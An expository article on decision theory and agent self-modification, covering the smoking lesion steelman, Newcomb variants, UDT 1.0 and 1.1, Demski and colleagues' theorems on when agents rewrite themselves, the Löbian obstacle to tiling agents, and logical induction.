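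Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) tries to find a problem with EDT that doesn't come from learning too much. It repairs an older puzzle in which a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, so an EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be bad news about its genes. In the new version, half of all robots like smoking and value it at +10, and the other half value it at −1. A hunter has a list of the robots that like smoking and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. The part of a robot that calculates what to do uses its true utility function, but the part that holds its beliefs doesn't know which function that is. A robot can learn what it likes only from what it does. All robots occasionally act at random.

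If only the smoke-lovers chose to smoke, smoking would be evidence that a robot will be destroyed, so EDT smoke-lovers would stop. If nobody chose to smoke, smoking would be no evidence of this, so they would start again. According to a formula one commenter worked out, they settle in between, smoking about 1.5 times as often as the other robots, which smoke only at random. A robot that smokes is then 60% likely to be a smoke-lover. An EDT smoke-lover therefore values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50 and not smoking at about −50, so it rarely smokes. But abstaining does nothing to protect it. A CDT smoke-lover treats the chance of destruction as 50% either way, so it values smoking at −40 and not smoking at −50, and it smokes.

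It is less clear that an EDT robot would turn itself into a CDT robot. Another commenter suggested that all EDT robots might, if the new self could consult the true utility function. Demski replied that the robots that dislike smoking would object, because they don't know that they dislike it and expect that a CDT successor might smoke. They could write a dislike of smoking into the successor, but doing so would itself be evidence about what they like, which could cancel any reason to switch. The commenter agreed that the idea didn't work.

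CDT can also do worse than EDT in a variant of the puzzle from the same discussion. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that is about to be destroyed, but −90 to one that isn't, because it makes the robot ill afterwards. Not smoking is worth 0, and the robots don't mind being destroyed. A CDT smoke-lover calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover treats its smoking as proof that it is a smoke-lover, and correctly expects to gain 10. Someone else defended CDT's answer on the grounds that a robot that can't look inside itself has no other way to know which type it is. The baseball bets are therefore better evidence than the robot puzzle that an EDT agent would sometimes want to act like a CDT agent.

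### Does the incentive show that the theory is defective?

An agent may want to stop following its decision theory even if the theory is right, because it can have a good reason to constrain its later self that has nothing to do with the theory. Meacham gives the examples of someone who expects to forget how a coin landed, someone who expects to start caring only about money, and an alcoholic who expects to give in if she goes to a bar. He therefore considers only agents that expect to update their beliefs properly, keep the same goals, and go on following their theory. He calls a theory self-recommending if, by its own standard, acting on it is among the best ways for such an agent to act. EDT fails this test in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

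CDT fails it even without a predictor. In a puzzle called Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size in utility, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is thrown out of Eden and loses 10. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she accepts each one and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had bound herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden. The example requires infinitely many choices, so it may have little bearing on agents that can make only finitely many.

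Defenders of CDT answer more generally that a theory can correctly recommend acquiring a disposition to act irrationally, as with the drug in Parfit's robbery. Arbital quotes the philosopher James Joyce making a similar point about Newcomb's problem. Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel can admit that she would have been better off as Irene's type, but in doing so she is wishing she had been given Irene's options. Taking the $1,000 is still the best thing to do given the options Rachel actually has.

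Arbital objects that Rachel's type isn't separate from her decision. The predictor responds only to whether people take one box, whatever theory they use and whatever their reasons. This is unlike a being that hits CDT agents with a sledgehammer, which would show nothing about CDT. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the predictor still favours some agents over others. He compares Newcomb's problem with Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon gives the million to people disposed to take both boxes, and finds the two completely analogous. But if the demon rewards people for what they will do in that very case, EDT recommends taking both boxes there, so an EDT agent would have no reason to change. The comparison works better against someone who always takes one box than against EDT.

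Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that an agent's wish to commit itself is only weak evidence against its decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes its forecast after the agent decides whether to commit and before it chooses between the boxes, so the agent loses its influence over what the box contains. Similarly, when the boxes are transparent, an EDT agent sees what is in them before it chooses. It makes sense for an agent to judge the situation differently after such an event.

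CDT can't be defended this way in the sequential sale, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and neither the boxes nor the buyer's information about them changes between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer loses 20 cents only because CDT treats his present choice differently from his future ones. Abram Demski, who made a related argument, notes that both theories are dynamically inconsistent but only CDT is open to this kind of Dutch book, though he isn't sure how much weight Dutch books should carry. The sale is still a stronger argument against CDT than the wish to take one box, because the buyer could have avoided any loss by refusing both offers.

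That doesn't settle whether CDT is wrong about Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a version of CDT in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set least favorable to it. In one set, the first box is probably empty, and in another, the second box is. This buyer buys neither box, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the fault could lie in how standard CDT forms its probabilities rather than in its reliance on causal reasoning.

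Another defence, which Meacham attributes to Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, is that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. On this view, Eve does badly because she can't commit herself to stopping, not because her theory is wrong. Meacham rejects this principle, but he shows that it would help EDT more than CDT. An EDT agent that could bind itself before looking into the transparent boxes would probably get the million. But if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, a CDT agent would never have an incentive to commit to one box or rewrite itself, even if it could bind itself in any way it liked. It would take both boxes and probably get 1,000 dollars.

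## Does an updateless agent have any reason left to rewrite itself?

CDT and EDT agents have a reason to rewrite themselves when they expect a later self to abandon the policy that looks best now. An updateless agent keeps judging its actions from its prior, so it should have much less reason to rewrite itself. Whether any reason remains depends on which version of UDT it follows and on what its environment responds to.

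### Two formulas

Demski and colleagues define the two versions by what the agent maximises. In words, with u for utility and o for an observation:

UDT 1.0: respond to o with the action a that maximises E[u | I respond to o with a]

UDT 1.1: follow the policy π that maximises E[u | my policy is π]

E is the expected value according to the prior. A UDT 1.0 agent that sees o works out how well things go on average, over everything that might have happened, if it responds to o with a. A UDT 1.1 agent does this for complete policies and then follows the best one's prescription for o. Both versions treat the agent's own behaviour as evidence, as EDT does, but unlike EDT they don't assume in the calculation that o has happened.

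The original proposal, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), treats the world as a program that runs the agent's code somewhere inside it. His program for counterfactual mugging has two branches. On heads, it runs the agent's code and subtracts 100 dollars if the agent pays. On tails, it runs Omega's forecast of what the agent would do on heads, and adds 10,000 dollars if Omega predicts payment. Seeing heads doesn't delete the tails branch, so the agent still counts it and pays. With these stakes, paying has the higher expected payoff as long as the forecast is right more than 50.5% of the time.

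The agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The agent never updates explicitly, but the policy that scores best on average is to state the share of red balls among those left. After one red ball is drawn, that is four in nine, the same answer an updating agent would give. As with the chess agent's games as white and as black, what the agent does in one case doesn't affect its score in another.

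Dai's agent gets its probabilities from a "mathematical intuition", a function that estimates what would happen in the world if the agent's code gave a certain output. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) compares UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1, which differ mainly in what this function takes as input. In UDT 1.0, it takes one observation and one action. In UDT 1.1, it takes a whole policy, so the agent can do the entire calculation before it observes anything and then follow the result.

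The number of policies a UDT 1.1 agent has to compare grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. If there are 20 possible observations and two actions for each, it has to compare 2^20 = 1,048,576 policies. A UDT 1.0 agent compares two actions each time it observes something.

### Taking the modifications out of a policy

To find out whether a UDT agent would rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues need to compare agents that do with agents that don't. They mark some of the agent's actions as self-modifying, which means that each one forces the agent to respond in a fixed way to one or more observations. Each also has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to, and no observer can tell the difference.

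We can now remove the self-modifications from any policy. We replace each self-modifying action with its harmless counterpart and write the responses that the modification would have forced directly into the policy. If one of those responses is itself a self-modification, we repeat the process until none are left. The result, the effective policy, produces the same outward behaviour as the original without any rewriting.

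Take the version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent can press a button before the toss to make its later self pay:

| | Before the toss | When Omega asks for 10 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Policy as written | Press the button | Refuse |
| Effective policy | Pretend to press the button | Pay |

The refusal in the first row never happens, because the button overrides it. An observer would see an agent that seems to press a button and later pays, whichever row the agent followed.

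The procedure works only if it always ends and always gives the same result. Demski and colleagues therefore exclude problems in which modifications trigger one another forever, or in which two modifications force different responses to the same observation and the result depends on which one we remove first. They also assume that modifications never fail, and that what a modification changes does not depend on the current policy.

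### Why UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a rewrite

The theorem needs one assumption about the environment, which Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness: if two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility. Omega satisfies it if it cares only about whether the agent would end up paying, and not about whether a button made it pay. With this assumption, the proof is short:

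1. Take any policy π that includes a self-modification. Its effective policy, eff(π), includes none.
2. Since eff(π) has no modifications to remove, it is its own effective policy. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy.
3. By Policy Fairness, π and eff(π) have the same expected utility.
4. A UDT 1.1 agent can choose eff(π). For every self-modifying policy, then, there is one just as good that modifies nothing, so no self-modifying policy can beat all the others.

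This is Theorem 1, which allows ties. In the example, pressing the button is worth 45 dollars, and so is pretending to press it and then paying, so the agent may still press it. If pressing the button costs a dollar, pressing is worth only 44 dollars, and the agent does best by leaving the button alone and paying when Omega asks, which is still worth 45.

This result depends on the agent's decision theory as well as on fairness. A CDT agent facing the same fair Omega wants to press the button because it takes its later refusal as given. A UDT 1.1 agent instead chooses a single policy that covers both whether to press the button and how to behave later.

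Policy Fairness is also less demanding than the condition Everitt and colleagues relied on, under which the environment responds only to what the agent actually does. It allows Omega to respond to what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. But the assumption uses the agent's own expected utilities. If the agent wrongly believes that Omega gives a bonus to anyone who presses the button, the assumption fails and the agent may want to press it, even if Omega is actually fair.

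Demski and colleagues find their own theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation determines everything the agent will ever do, so the self making one decision never has to trust the self making another. Repeating the calculation at each step wouldn't help, because the agent still wouldn't be reasoning about what its other selves are like.

They also think nobody could build a powerful agent this way, since a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation, and its earlier self can't know in advance what that thinking will lead to. They therefore want a result that satisfies the Vingean Principle, a requirement from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that an agent should be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. UDT 1.0 looks like a better candidate, because it chooses each response separately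 while uncertain about the others.

### Two buttons

Choosing each response separately has a drawback, which Demski and colleagues illustrate with a choice between a red and a green button. The agent presses one. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of doing so, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. The experimenter explains these payments at the start, and the agent remembers them throughout.

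A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies worth 10, 5, 0 and 0 dollars, and presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent considers one choice at a time. Suppose it thinks the other choice will be green with probability p, whatever it does now:

Green: 10 × p

Red: 5 × (1 − p)

Red is better whenever p is less than 1/3. If p is 0.2, for example, green is worth 2 dollars and red is worth 4. If the agent has the same belief at both choices, it presses red twice and gets 5 dollars when it could have had 10. Knowing itself better wouldn't help, because an agent that is certain it will press red the other time values green at nothing and red at 5 dollars, so it presses red and its prediction comes true.

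The two choices are separate decisions only because the agent knows which one it is making. If it couldn't tell the first from the second, it would make the same observation both times and respond the same way. Pressing green would then be worth 10 dollars and pressing red 5, so UDT 1.0 would press green every time.

A different prior could also help the agent succeed. If it expects to make the same choice both times, pressing green is evidence that it will press green the other time too, and green is again worth 10 dollars. But the UDT 1.0 formula doesn't guarantee such a prior. According to McAllister, Dai doesn't say precisely how the mathematical intuition works, so whether the agent succeeds depends on a part of it that the theory doesn't fully specify.

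Expecting to choose alike can even do harm. Suppose the experimenter pays 10 dollars only if the agent presses a different button each time. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks each time that its other choice is 60% likely to be green, red has the higher expected payoff both times (6 dollars against 4), so it presses red twice and gets nothing. UDT 1.1 has two equally good policies, red then green or green then red. It can pick either, but because it loses its memory between the two choices, it has to break the tie the same way both times.

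Now give the UDT 1.0 agent a third option at its first choice in the original game. It can press green and also rewrite its later self to press green. With p at 0.2, its options are:

| First choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Press green | $2 |
| Press red | $4 |
| Press green and rewrite the later self | $10 |

The agent has a strict incentive to rewrite itself and would pay up to 6 dollars to do so. It could also turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent beforehand, which would earn it the same 10 dollars and protect it from similar mistakes elsewhere.

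The game is fair, because the experimenter pays according to which buttons the agent presses, regardless of why it presses them. There is no predictor, and the agent hasn't learned anything that makes it abandon an earlier plan. It expects its later self to press the wrong button, and the later self has a sensible reason to do so, because it expects the same of the agent.

### Assuming the problem away

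To prove a theorem for UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues add an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, considered separately, must also look at least as good to the agent as what it currently does in that situation. An agent that presses red twice violates this because pressing green twice is a better policy, but green looks worse than red at each choice.

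According to Theorem 2, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if both Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold. To prove this, suppose the agent did strictly prefer one at some observation, so that its policy includes that action. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy, which never prescribes self-modification, is just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the action it prescribes for that observation must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

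The proof is valid, but the part of Policy Coordination it uses is almost exactly what the theorem is meant to show. Policy Coordination covers every policy the agent could have, while the proof applies it only to the agent's own policy with the modifications removed. In the button game, this means assuming that pressing green looks at least as good as pressing green and rewriting the later self.

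Demski and colleagues make a similar criticism. The agent ends up trusting itself because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, and not because of anything about how it decides. (Their Theorem 3 replaces the assumption with several about what the agent knows of its own decision rule.)

So, at least with an unlucky prior, a UDT 1.0 agent loses money in a fair game and would fix itself if it could. A UDT 1.1 agent doesn't have this defect, and it can have a reason to rewrite itself only if Policy Fairness fails.

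### When the environment responds to the procedure itself

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could punish agents for staying as they are. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it can walk in another direction. It would be unfair to punish it for running on a particular type of processor, or for being written in C++ instead of Python.

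Suppose that before Omega's game begins, an inspector imposes a 60-dollar fine on every agent that uses UDT. An agent that keeps its rule and pays Omega can expect 45 − 60 = −15 dollars. If it first replaces itself with a short program that just pays Omega on request, it avoids the fine and can expect 45 dollars. The original agent and the program behave the same way towards Omega, but the inspector treats them differently, so Policy Fairness fails and the UDT 1.1 agent rewrites itself.

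The agent can hardly be blamed for rewriting itself, since we could invent an inspector who fines any decision rule, including whichever one turns out to be correct. An agent that refused to change would pay the fine. The UDT agent loses nothing it cares about by rewriting itself, and it still pays Omega whenever its old rule would have.

A problem can be unfair in this sense even without a hostile inspector. Comparing a million policies takes time and electricity, while looking up an answer takes almost none of either. An agent that finds the best policy and then replaces itself with a table of responses behaves as before but uses less of both. Policy Fairness excludes such cases by assuming that two agents with the same effective policy do equally well. In these cases, a UDT 1.1 agent can have a reason to rewrite itself to run more efficiently, but this doesn't suggest that UDT chooses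 the wrong actions.

People disagree more about whether predictors are fair. Policy Fairness counts Newcomb's predictor as fair because the predictor responds to what the agent would do. Defenders of CDT can answer that this definition assumes UDT's point of view. If fairness required payoffs to depend only on what the agent physically does, Newcomb's problem would be unfair, and a CDT agent would have no reason to rewrite itself in the fair problems that Everitt and colleagues modelled.

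In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz rejects the idea that an agent's success shows its choice was rational. He discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. He thinks the rational choice is to take both of Newcomb's boxes, even when they are transparent.

Theorem 1 can't settle this dispute, because it is about whether an agent wants to keep its rule, not whether the rule is rational. It does show that UDT 1.1 is stable in a wider range of environments than CDT. Any environment that responds only to what the agent physically does also satisfies Policy Fairness, but many environments that satisfy Policy Fairness, including Newcomb's problem, give a CDT agent a reason to change its rule. If stability counts in favour of a theory, it favours UDT 1.1 over CDT.

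### Opponents who see commitments but can't predict dispositions

Omega can tell what an agent would do by examining it. Most people can't do that to one another, but they can often see when someone has made a binding commitment. An updateless agent may therefore want to rewrite itself so that others can see it is committed.

Suppose a raider is thinking of stealing grain worth 100 dollars. The agent could retaliate afterwards, which would cost it another 20 dollars but hurt the raider so much that he would stay away if he expected it. The agent could also rewrite itself so that it retaliates automatically. The raider assumes that anyone who hasn't done this will let the theft go, unless he can predict otherwise. What the agent gets depends on what he is able to find out:

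| Agent's policy | He predicts what the agent would do | He sees only outward actions | He checks the code for a retaliation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't rewrite, let the theft go | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Don't rewrite, retaliate | $0 | −$120 | −$120 |
| Pretend to rewrite, retaliate | $0 | $0 | −$120 |
| Rewrite | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the raider can predict the agent, UDT 1.1 does well without a rewrite. Its policy of retaliating keeps him away, so it never has to retaliate. CDT and EDT agents would need the rewrite. Demski and colleagues point out, in discussing nuclear deterrence, that such agents can't credibly threaten costly retaliation because they would see no point in it after an attack.

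If the raider sees only outward actions, the agent can do equally well by rewriting itself or by acting as if it had, so it again has no strict preference for rewriting. This assumes that the agent can perfectly imitate every self-modification. If it can't, even a raider who never looks at the code could give the agent a reason to rewrite itself.

The third raider looks for a simple rule in the code but can't follow a long calculation of expected utility. He treats two agents differently even though both would retaliate, so Policy Fairness fails. Without rewriting itself, the UDT 1.1 agent can do no better than accept the theft without retaliating and lose 100 dollars, so it would pay up to 100 dollars for the rewrite.

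The agent's earlier and later selves agree about everything here. Both think the agent should let the theft go if it hasn't rewritten itself, since retaliating would only cost another 20 dollars. Both also think it is better for the agent to have rewritten itself before the raider arrives. So the agent is dynamically consistent, even though its decision rule doesn't tile.

This case is harder to dismiss than the inspector's fine, because real opponents are often like the third raider. The raider is partly to blame, since he can't see that an agent without an explicit rule might retaliate too. But the agent's weakness is also partly to blame, since outsiders can't easily check how it will decide. If it could prove to the raider that it would retaliate, it could keep its decision rule and lose nothing.

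The agent could also bind itself more mildly, with a public contract like the one Nesov describes for counterfactual mugging. If retaliating would cost the agent 20 dollars and failing to retaliate would cost it 50, a raider who reads the contract will expect retaliation and stay away. Under Theorem 1, this doesn't count as self-modification.

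## What must an agent believe about its later self to leave it alone?

If an agent could work out in advance everything its later self would do, it could check those choices one at a time and change only the bad ones. UDT 1.1 comes close to this, because it settles its whole policy in a single calculation. An agent that still has thinking to do can't check its later choices this way, so it needs some other reason to leave its later self alone.

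Suppose someone has to leave a chess game halfway through, and a grandmaster offers to finish it for her. She can't predict his moves, because if she could, she would already play as well as he does. But she knows that he is a stronger player and that he wants her side to win, so she can expect him to do better than she would, even if she has no opinion about any particular move.

The Vingean principle is a general version of this. Demski and colleagues explain that since the agent can't predict its successor's choices, its trust has to come from more abstract reasoning about what the successor is like. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that writers can't realistically portray characters much cleverer than themselves. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (2015) is about agents whose future versions may be far more intelligent than they are. But the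 problem arises even if the later self is no cleverer, if it has had more time to think.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who formulated the principle in 2013, studied agents that reason by formal proof. Say an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. All its proofs use the same system of axioms and rules, T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. It now wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. (The successor could simply be the agent tomorrow.) Handing over is an action too, so the agent has to prove that it is safe. The natural argument goes like this:

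1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. The agent doesn't know which actions those will be, so it can't check them one by one. It needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. The agent can rely only on what T proves, so T has to prove this principle about itself.

The argument fails at the last step. By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can also prove S. So the agent can establish the principle for a particular action only if T can prove that this action is safe, which means the agent must still check actions one by one.

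The agent also cannot ignore the remaining actions on the grounds that its successor will never take them. That would require using T to prove that some statement has no proof in T, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself.

T cannot safely take its own reliability for granted. If T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it could prove that 0 = 1. From there it could prove anything, including that every action is safe.

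LessWrong's *tiling agents* page calls this inability to form trust the Löbian obstacle. An agent can get around it by choosing a successor with a weaker proof system. Let T be a proof system, and let T1 be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T1. If we build T2 from T1 and T3 from T2 in the same way, an agent that starts with T3 can hand over to a successor three times. The last successor uses T and can't approve another one as strong as itself.

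An agent with perfectly reliable axioms could still be unable to approve its own unchanged self of tomorrow, so a failure to approve successors is not a reason to think they are unsafe. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could have the same problem, since it needs a proof before any rewrite and its new code may still rely on proofs in the same system.

### Replacing proof with probability

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The observation concerns a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. If something like Löb's theorem applied to this reasoner, then for any threshold above zero, it could prove S whenever it could prove "if my probability for S is at least this high, then S is true".

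We can test this with a threshold of 0.5 and let S be the statement 0 = 1. The reasoner can prove that S is false, so it can prove that it assigns "not S" a probability of at least, say, 0.9. If it also knows that the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it assigns S a probability of at most 0.1.

The reasoner can prove that the claim "my probability for S is at least 0.5" is false. A false claim implies anything, so the reasoner can also prove "if my probability for S is at least 0.5, then S is true". But it can't prove S without contradicting itself, because it has already proved that S is false. Löb's theorem therefore has no counterpart here. T can't argue this way, because it can't prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

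The usual proof of Löb's theorem breaks down for a probabilistic reasoner because it requires exact self-knowledge. The proof uses the fact that whenever the theory T proves a sentence, T also proves that it proves that sentence. A probabilistic reasoner knows its own probabilities only approximately, with an error that can be as small as we like but not zero.

This removes an obstacle to trust but doesn't provide a reason for it. Armstrong didn't prove that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. Such a reasoner also has to exist, and preferably be able to run on a computer. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a framework for probabilities that refer to themselves, but Demski and colleagues note that it isn't computationally feasible.

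Demski and colleagues try to supply the missing result for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent can leave its later self alone if it expects no gain from changing it, without having to prove that everything the later self does will be safe.

### Five assumptions about the later self

Their Theorem 3 is about a UDT 1.0 agent, which chooses each response separately. The mathematics doesn't mention time, but it is easiest to picture one choice now and another later. Three letters stand for particular actions:

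- m is an action the agent could take now that would also rewrite its later response
- h is the harmless counterpart of m, which looks the same but rewrites nothing
- f is the later response that m would force

U(a) is the expected utility, according to the prior, of responding with a now, and U(a, b) is the expected utility of responding with a now and b later. The action a can be any that rewrites nothing, and b can be any later response.

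We also need two descriptions of a later response:

- J is whichever b belongs to the pair with the highest U(a, b)
- R is whichever b has the highest expected utility when the agent considers the later choice separately, as UDT 1.0 does

The agent can reason about J and R without knowing which responses they are, just as people can talk about the winner of tomorrow's race. The theorem therefore satisfies the Vingean principle.

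Under *Limited Self-Modification*, m changes exactly one response, and f can't itself be a self-modification. The changed response must belong to an observation other than the one the agent is responding to now. This rules out chains in which one rewrite sets off another.

*Fine-Grained Fairness* means that forcing a response is worth exactly as much as making it freely:

U(m) = U(h, f)

This plays the same role as Policy Fairness in Theorems 1 and 2, but it compares single actions instead of whole policies.

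*Faith in Joint Argmax* concerns what the agent expects from a choice it hasn't identified. (Argmax is the mathematical term for whichever option makes a quantity largest.)

max U(a, J) ≥ max U(a, b)

The right-hand side is the value of the best specific pair of responses. The left-hand side is the value the agent expects if it picks its present action knowing only that the later response will be the one from the best pair, whichever that is. The assumption is that this vaguer knowledge does not lower the value the agent expects.

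*Action Coordination* means that the agent is certain that the later response that looks best separately is also part of the best pair:

P(R = J) = 1

*Knowledge of Decision Procedure* means that the agent is certain that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, whatever UDT 1.0 turns out to recommend:

P(later response = R) = 1

The proof starts with the value of rewriting and ends with the value of the best action that rewrites nothing. At each step, the value stays the same or goes up:

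| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| U(m) = U(h, f) | Fine-Grained Fairness, with Limited Self-Modification ensuring that f is the only change |
| U(h, f) ≤ max U(a, f) | h is one of the actions that rewrite nothing |
| max U(a, f) ≤ max U(a, b) | f is one of the possible later responses |
| max U(a, b) ≤ max U(a, J) | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| max U(a, J) = max U(a, R) | Action Coordination |
| max U(a, R) = max U(a) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

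The last step works because the agent is already certain that its later response will be R, so supposing this changes none of its estimates. Therefore U(m) is at most max U(a), and the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, even if it has no idea what its later self will do.

### The two buttons again

The game with the red and green buttons is a useful test of these assumptions. Two greens pay 10 dollars, two reds pay 5, and a mixed pair pays nothing, so the best pair is green and green, and J is green.

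Suppose the agent is certain that both presses will be green. Pressing green now is worth 10 dollars without any rewriting, so the agent has no incentive to rewrite its later self.

Now suppose that, at each press, the agent thinks the other press is only 20% likely to be green. Red looks better at each press, so R is red and Action Coordination fails. Each self presses red because it doubts the other will press green, even if the later self follows UDT 1.0 perfectly and the earlier self knows this. The earlier self therefore has an incentive to rewrite the later one.

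An agent can also want to rewrite a later self that would have done the right thing. Suppose it knows that its later self will press whichever button belongs to the best pair, but it hasn't worked out which button that is and gives each a 50% chance. Comparing 10 with 5 takes no effort, of course, but a comparison of millions of pairs could take longer than the agent has. Its options now look like this:

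Press green: 0.5 × 10 = 5

Press red: 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

Press green and rewrite the later self: 10

Faith in Joint Argmax fails because the agent expects only 5 dollars from the best pair when it doesn't know which pair that is. It would pay up to 5 dollars to make its later self press green, even though the later self was going to do so anyway.

Demski and colleagues also prove an earlier version of the theorem, which requires that if the agent learned its response to one observation, this would never change which response to another is best. The button game fails this condition even if the agent is certain it will press green twice, because if it learned that the other press was red, red would become the better choice. Theorem 3 covers choices that interact like this, as long as the agent is certain that choosing separately will produce the best pair.

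### Knowing how good an unknown move will be

Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Suppose a player has 40 legal moves. If she considered one particular move, she would give herself a 90% chance of winning with it, and she would give herself 50% with any other. The assumption requires her to give herself at least a 90% chance of winning if she plays the best move available. But she might reasonably say 60%, because she hasn't considered every move yet and doesn't know that such a strong one exists.

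It is much easier to defend the belief that the best move is at least as good as any move she has already examined. But the proof needs a stronger assumption, because m might force the response she hasn't examined. Demski and colleagues therefore say this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent doesn't have to know what it will do, but it has to estimate how well it will do as accurately as if it knew.

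More exactly, its estimate has to be at least that high, so an overconfident agent, such as a player who is sure she can win from any position, also satisfies the assumption. Apart from Limited Self-Modification, which restricts the available rewrites, the assumptions and the conclusion are all about the agent's own beliefs. If a button player is wrongly certain that its later self will press green, it may leave that self alone and get nothing. Theorem 3 gives conditions under which an agent will trust its later self, but they don't guarantee that the trust is deserved.

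Demski and colleagues point out other weaknesses. The agent has to estimate its own estimates, which a realistic probability distribution may be unable to do. The limits on self-modification are also severe. The researchers expect to be able to relax these limits, but think some would have to remain for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can't learn from the consequences of a permanent rewrite whether it was a good idea, because those consequences never end.

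An unreviewed and undated working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption. It appears on the personal site of a mathematics PhD student who gives only the name Ed. The note argues, in a step that is easy to check, that the incentive to rewrite can be no larger than the amount by which the agent's expectation falls short of what Faith in Joint Argmax requires. That shortfall is 5 dollars in the last version of the button game. The note also makes the more ambitious claim that, under several further conditions, the shortfall averages out to zero as the agent learns. Even if that is right, the agent could still strongly prefer to rewrite itself at particular moments, provided that those moments become rare enough.

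### Trusting a later self's beliefs

Demski and colleagues use logical induction to give a more realistic account of agents that haven't finished thinking. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed this framework, in which a program called a logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises those probabilities as it calculates.

The usual standard for probabilities is that nobody should be able to construct a Dutch book against them. This is too strict for someone who is still calculating, because a bookmaker who had already finished the calculation could always win. A logical inductor only has to ensure that no betting strategy a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount.

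This standard is enough to prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. Suppose that on day n it thinks there is a 50% chance that the millionth digit of pi is even, and that it will have calculated the digit by some later day N. It should then expect its later probability to be close to 1 or close to 0, with equal chances, so the average of its possible later probabilities is the same as its present one. For a statement S and a threshold p, two of the results are roughly:

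P_n(S) ≈ E_n[P_N(S)]

P_n(S | P_N(S) > p) ≳ p

The subscripts show the day on which the inductor makes each estimate. The curly signs mean that any error shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the inductor may break both rules when n is small. Under the second formula, if the inductor learned today only that it would later be more than 99% sure that the digit was even, it would now be at least about 99% sure too. T couldn't prove this sort of thing about its own proofs.

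The exact version of the second result uses a slightly blurred threshold, because with a sharp one the result would fail for self-referential statements such as "on day N, this statement will have a probability below 0.99". If the probability on day N is above 0.99, the statement is false, so an inductor that learns of that probability should reject the statement.

An agent can have this kind of self-trust and still want to rewrite its later self. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of pi, so that even counts as heads and odd as tails. Today the agent gives each possibility a 50% chance, so the policy of paying is worth 45 dollars, as it was with the coin. By tomorrow it will have calculated the digit, and if the digit is even, a later self that updates on this will refuse to pay.

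Today's self agrees that tomorrow's self will be right about the digit, but it would still pay up to 45 dollars to make tomorrow's self hand over the money, as long as Omega bases its prediction on the rewritten agent. The two selves disagree about what to do with the information, and better information can't settle that. In the button game, too, a later self may correctly believe that the first press was red while the earlier self still wishes that both would press green.

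An agent that trusts its later self's beliefs has good reason to leave the decision to that better-informed self when its goals stay the same and nobody responds to what it would have done in other circumstances. Everitt and colleagues found self-modification pointless under these conditions. Demski has recently moved towards cases like this, in which agents update on what they learn. According to *Abram Demski*, a page about his work from the research programme MATS, he represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other. The self-trust results don't answer this question, because the second inductor isn't a later stage of the first.

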